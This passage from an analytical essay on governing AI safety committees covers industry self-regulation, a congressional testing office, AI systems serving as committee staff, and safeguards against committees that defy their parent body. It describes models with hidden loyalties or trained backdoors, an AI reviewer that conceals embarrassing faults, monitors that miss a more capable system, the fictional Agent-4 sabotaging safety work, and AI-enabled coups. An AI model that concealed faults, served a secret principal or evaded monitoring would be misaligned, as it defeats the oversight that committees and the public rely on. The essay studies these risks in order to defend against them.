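Such a body can still do some good, because companies may leave a costly test to one another, just as parents that share an overseer may leave an audit to one another. Suppose an extra test costs the company that runs it 3 and is worth 2 to each of the three companies, because it lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. No company would run the test alone, but if SAFA makes all three run it, each pays 3 and gets 6.

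Now suppose a more thorough test costs 7, is still worth 2 to each company, and is also worth 20 to the public. Each time a company runs it, society gains 26 at a cost of 7. But if all three ran it, each would pay 7 and gain 6, so a body loyal to the three companies would reject it.

SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Austin argues that this kind of self-regulation works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no such agency oversees SAFA. An agency with authority over SAFA could require the more thorough test.

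SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round, and some people in the industry worry that the standards could later keep competitors out. The three companies would also have less reason to accept expensive tests if Meta, a large rival, could skip them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

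The people under discussion for SAFA's posts show how small this field is. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject very well, but if Barnes took the post while still running METR, she would be advising the body that accredits METR's rivals.

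### An evaluator for Congress

Congress already hears from outside evaluators. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident. But METR could investigate that incident only because OpenAI opened its records, and Congress cannot count on a company doing so next time.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in an essay for a Washington think tank that Congress cannot rely on the executive's evaluators. They worry that someone might train a model to secretly favour a particular person or organisation. Government staff increasingly use the same few commercial models to draft memos and summarise evidence, so a slight slant could influence many decisions. The executive's testers have good reason to look for a slant towards a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for one towards the president.

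The executive also has power over the companies that could introduce such a slant. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers in 2025, and other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues point out that a company might slant its models to win a contract without being ordered to, though they do not claim that anyone has built loyalty to the president into a model.

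One proposal is to create an independent technical team under Congress, either in an existing agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

It would need deep access to do this. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams succeeded only if they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A team that could only question the model failed.

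Congress would appoint, pay and dismiss the team's head. That should protect the team from the president, who can now dismiss members of executive commissions at will. The dispute over the register of copyrights suggests that the law should state clearly which branch the head belongs to. The team would still be vulnerable to Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment had a board with equal numbers from each party, but a new majority closed it by ending its funding. And if the president's party controlled both chambers, it might not want the team to find that an AI system was loyal to the president. The team would be safer if the minority party could also order tests.

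Somebody in Congress would have to read the office's reports. A select committee on AI could do so. It could reserve seats for members of the armed services, commerce and judiciary committees, much as the Senate did for other committees when it created its intelligence committee. Members of the AI committee could read in private the kind of evidence that METR had to leave out of its public report.

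### The case for executive bodies

There are good reasons to leave most of the testing with the executive. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced models. Intelligence and defence agencies know secrets about weapons and cyberattacks that testers need to judge the most dangerous abilities. The executive can also act on a bad result the same day, for instance by suspending a contract, while Congress would have to hold hearings or pass a law. The power that worries Dillingham and colleagues also gives companies a reason to cooperate.

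ETV Bharat reports that some people in the industry doubt the Commerce Department's centre has enough expertise and money for increasingly complex models. A new office under Congress might not do better, since it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

Congress can use both the executive's testers and an office of its own. Suppose the executive's testers find 90% of hidden loyalties to a company but never look for loyalties to the president, while a small congressional office finds 40% of both. Replacing the testers with the office would reduce the share of company loyalties found from 90% to 40%. Together, if their mistakes were independent, they would find 94% of loyalties to a company and 40% of those to the president. The law creating the office should make it responsible for looking for loyalties to the president, so that neither group leaves the work to the other.

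## When a committee relies on or commands advanced AI

More than 60% of US federal employees use AI every day, according to *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A four-person safety committee with several hundred pages to read before each release has more reason than most to use it too. An AI system that reads the files for the committee adds a link to the chain of delegation. A committee might also eventually direct an AI system so capable that the parent body could no longer dismiss the committee.

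### AI systems as a committee's staff

In the earlier example, a chain of three links, each holding 90% of the time, passed on 73% of decisions intact. Adding an AI system as a fourth link of the same quality lowers this to 66%. It is still worth adding if the committee does its work badly without it. If overwork had reduced the committee's link to 70%, and the AI system brought it back to 90%, the chain would improve from 57% to 66%.

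*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a general way to decide whether to delegate to an agent. The decision depends on the agent's alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's), its accuracy, and its reach (the problems it can work on and the actions it can take).

In one of their examples, Alice has access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and is equally likely to face any of them. She can open the box she faces or leave it shut. She leaves the last one shut, so she expects 0.67. Bob has the same aims and beliefs, but he also has access to two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If he is equally likely to face any of the five, he expects 1.9. Alice gains by sending Bob even if he keeps 1 for himself, because that leaves her 0.9.

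The same reasoning applies to a committee's reading. Suppose a release comes with 100 test records, and ten of them each contain a serious fault. The committee's analysts have time to read 20 records, chosen at random, and spot 90% of the faults in them, so on average they find 1.8 of the ten. An AI system reads all 100 records but spots only 80% of the faults, and it never reports the four that would embarrass the company. It still reports 4.8 faults on average.

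The committee can do better by dividing the work if it knows that the embarrassing faults can only be in 40 particular records, such as those on past accidents, and that the other six faults are elsewhere. The AI system can then read everything while the analysts read 20 of those 40 records. Together they find 6.6 faults.

Herrmann and colleagues contrast this limited delegation with universal delegation, a willingness to hand over any decision at all, which requires far more. Even if the two sides share the same aims, the principal must trust the agent totally, which means that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that much too. If their aims may differ, the agent must share every preference between two options that she would have once she knew what it believed and wanted. The AI system in the example fails when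 the question concerns an embarrassing fault, but it is well worth using for other questions. A committee should therefore decide which tasks to give a system, rather than whether the system is trustworthy in general, since the answer to that will nearly always be no.

The framework assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and aims, which Herrmann and colleagues accept may not be true of neural networks. It also requires the committee to estimate how aligned the system is. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn this by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results, but add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. After fifty routine files, a committee may know that its AI system tends to drop caveats from its summaries, but it can't safely use trial and error to learn what the system leaves out before a disaster.

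### Lessons from government agencies

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to American administrative law for rules about giving AI systems part of the work of governing AI. Congress and the courts use this body of law to control expert agencies.

Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests giving AI systems similarly limited tasks and perhaps keeping some decisions, such as what level of risk counts as critical, largely for people. For example, an AI system could research the threshold at which a model needs a full safety evaluation and propose a figure, which an accountable person would then accept or reject.

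A court that cannot follow the science can still check an agency's procedure. It asks whether the agency looked at the whole record and gave its true reasons instead of inventing plausible ones afterwards. A safety committee could likewise require its AI system to cite a page for every claim and list the documents it did not use. Agencies must also invite comments on proposed rules, which brings in facts that only the people affected know. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to answer human comments. A committee that works in secret could at least let engineers and outside evaluators comment on the system's draft.

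Caputo also warns against intervening too often, though how often is too often remains disputed even for human agencies. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the laws they administer.

The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI, because a system's written explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to look inside models and follow their reasoning, which could give a better guarantee than anyone has with human officials. Kolt (2025) is more doubtful, arguing in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

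A committee can allow for Kolt's doubts by using the explanation only as a guide to the evidence. Suppose a summary makes 200 claims, each with a page reference, and 20 of the references do not support their claims. An analyst who checks ten references at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. But this check cannot reveal what the summary left out.

### Tools that come from the overseen company

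An AI company's safety committee will find it easiest to use the company's own models, which are already allowed to read its secret files. The company being overseen then supplies both the evidence and the model that reviews it. Even if the company intends no bias, a model it has trained to describe its products favorably might also describe their test results favorably.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems they evaluate. A company will not want to give a rival's product access to its secrets, but its committee could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers the committee controls. Such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, but a weaker model can still help the committee if it has different blind spots.

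Suppose the company's model finds 90% of ordinary faults and none of the embarrassing ones, while an open model finds 60% of both. With six ordinary faults and four embarrassing ones, the company's model would find an average of 5.4 faults and the open model would find 6. Together they would find about 8.2 if their mistakes are independent.

That condition may fail, because developers often train models on similar data, or on one another's output. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises the broader worry that when institutions oversee something far more capable than themselves, checks that used to work independently begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. If a committee, an outside evaluator and a regulator each independently miss a fault 20% of the time, all three miss it less than 1% of the time, but if they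 all rely on the same AI system's summary, they may all miss it 20% of the time.

The committee can also test the tool with planted faults, as Rahman proposed for human inspectors. The test is cheaper with an AI system because it needs no reward for looking. If the tool conceals one embarrassing fault in five, planting 20 such faults gives the committee a 99% chance of catching it at least once. The test fails if the tool can tell planted faults from real ones, or if it misbehaves only in circumstances that the committee never tries.

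### Hidden loyalties

Somebody might deliberately build such circumstances into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. The executive is the more awkward possibility for a safety committee, because the committee's assistant would then be working for someone the committee supervises.

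Simple forms of this are already possible. In a 2024 experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, researchers trained models to write sound code in one situation and insecure code in another. Straightforward attempts to remove the hidden behaviour failed. It is harder to build a model that pursues someone's interests at every opportunity, without needing a trigger. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for somebody in this way, but might soon acquire them.

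The position paper sounds more alarming. It reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they can only question the model. The two assessments are compatible, since a model can slant its answers in someone's favour without being able to carry out plans for him. The position paper also mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in public use can give one person's views special weight, but not that anyone meant to hide it.

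Detection depends on access to the model's weights and training data, as in the auditing experiment described earlier. A committee inside the company is well placed to demand both and to have an independent specialist examine them.

A clean audit is weak evidence without such access. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden loyalty. If the audit would catch 40% of such loyalties and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 3%. If it would catch 90%, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Preventing hidden loyalties may be easier than detecting them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers by default trust nobody, including their own executives, with access to the training process.

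### When the parent cannot enforce removal

A board can vote to dismiss a committee, but other people have to carry out the decision. Staff stop taking the committee's orders, an administrator cancels its passwords, and the bank stops honouring its signatures. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a dismissal can fail when staff refuse to go along with it. A committee that wanted to defy the board would normally need staff to cooperate too.

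*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a protection against seizures of power. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that can do the same work might obey whoever controls them. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to an institution's leaders, openly or secretly, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

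Exclusive access can begin as a safety measure. A board alarmed by a new model might reasonably let only the four members of its safety committee decide who uses it. But if the model can do the work of thousands of engineers, hackers and lobbyists, this also gives those four people more power than the board itself has.

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.5%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only three people, that chance rises to 73%.

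The threat of dismissal weakens as well. The committee member in an earlier example refused a favour worth 4 because he expected to lose 6 by accepting it. If the board could enforce only half its dismissals, he would expect to lose 3 and would accept. Rost describes the extreme case, in which the agent is a superintelligent AI. Delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its work and take its authority back, but the relationship may be reversed if the agent understands the principal much better than the principal understands the agent. A committee that alone commanded such an AI might be in a similar position relative to its parent.

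One objection is that a committee does not control the power stations, the chip factories or the police. Other companies also have capable models, which a board or government could use against it. The objection is strong if the committee's system is only slightly better than everyone else's. Nobody knows how large a lead the committee would need to overcome these obstacles, and no committee has tried, so the argument rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups.

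The plotters would also have to trust their own system. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters could not easily use other people to keep it under control, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This risk might deter a prudent committee, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control of the system after its parent body had already lost control of the committee.

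### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee facing such a system. The scenario is a fictional best guess about the future, so it can illustrate how a committee might fail but is not evidence that one will.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research and for its cybersecurity. An older system, Agent-3, helps find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo about this, the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee, with several government employees joining the company's leaders on it. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest.

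In *AI 2027*, worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring so work can continue at nearly full speed. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The fixes that follow remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims.

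The committee's obvious fault is that it includes the people it is supposed to oversee. Its vote might still have been loyal, since the White House also feared China and might have voted the same way on the same circumstantial evidence. The committee's greater weakness is that nobody on it can check Agent-4's work. By then, OpenBrain's staff understand the AI systems about as well as its board of directors understands the staff.

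In the other ending, the company slows down to develop a safer system, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #51*. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A system that reliably obeys a committee removes the danger of a rogue machine but makes the committee's loyalty more important.

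### Keeping the power to remove

A parent can split control so that no committee has enough power to defy it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group behind *AI 2027* now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. Critics can answer that more holders mean more chances of a disaster. If each of five holders had a 2% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one did that year would be nearly 10%. A parent can avoid some of this risk by dividing functions instead of handing out complete systems. One body could decide what the system may do, another control the computers, and a third read the records. None could act alone, though urgent decisions would take longer.

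Requiring several keys works in a similar way within one body. Suppose five people hold keys, any three can authorise a dangerous use, and each would go along with an unlawful order 20% of the time. The chance that at least three would do so is about 6%. If each keyholder can be reached in an emergency 80% of the time, at least three will be available 94% of the time, so the rule would rarely block an urgent, lawful use.

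The calculation fails if one leader chose all five keyholders, because they may all give in together, which pushes the risk back towards 20%. The parent should therefore appoint some of them and let outside bodies appoint others. It should also let any single keyholder pause the system. A keyholder could abuse this to obstruct the committee, so the pause might end after two days unless the parent extends it.

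Developers could also train systems to refuse unlawful orders, including orders to help a committee stay in office after its dismissal. The Foundation for American Innovation wants evaluators to check that models used in government are loyal to the law and the Constitution over any official in the executive branch. But people often disagree about what the law is. American judges disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whom the president may dismiss, and a system that acted on its own reading of the law would be taking the place of a court. A narrower rule avoids much of this problem. While two bodies dispute who is in charge, the system would help neither against the other and would wait for a court to decide. It should still let people switch it off, since it can refuse an order without resisting shutdown.

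Whoever controls the training could remove the refusals or add a secret exception. Changing the refusals should therefore require the same keys as a dangerous use, and independent auditors should test the system after each change.

Finally, the parent can demand a complete log of what the committee asks the system to do and what it does, but people can read only a small part of such a log. If the system takes a million actions a day and 1,000 of them belong to a forbidden plan, a person who reads 200 at random has an 18% chance of seeing any of them. Another AI system can read far more. *AI 2027* calculates that if monitoring gets 1% of the computing power and the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as the system it watches, it can check a tenth of the work. In this example, it would see about 100 of the 1,000 forbidden actions.

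The monitor might not recognise them, especially if the other system is much more capable. The monitor should come from a different supplier, and the parent should test it with planted entries. The log also has to be on computers that the committee cannot alter. If it contains secrets, a few members from each faction of the parent could have the right to read it.

A parent body can impose these safeguards only while the committee still has to obey it, so the board should make them a condition of giving the committee access to a powerful AI system. The board could also hold a key that it must renew every month for the system to keep running. It could then remove the committee by doing nothing, without needing the cooperation of the committee or anyone else. If the board forgot to renew the key, it would shut down a useful system by accident, but it could restart the system the next day. The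 arrangement works only if the key is secure, so someone other than the committee and its AI system should be in charge of protecting it.
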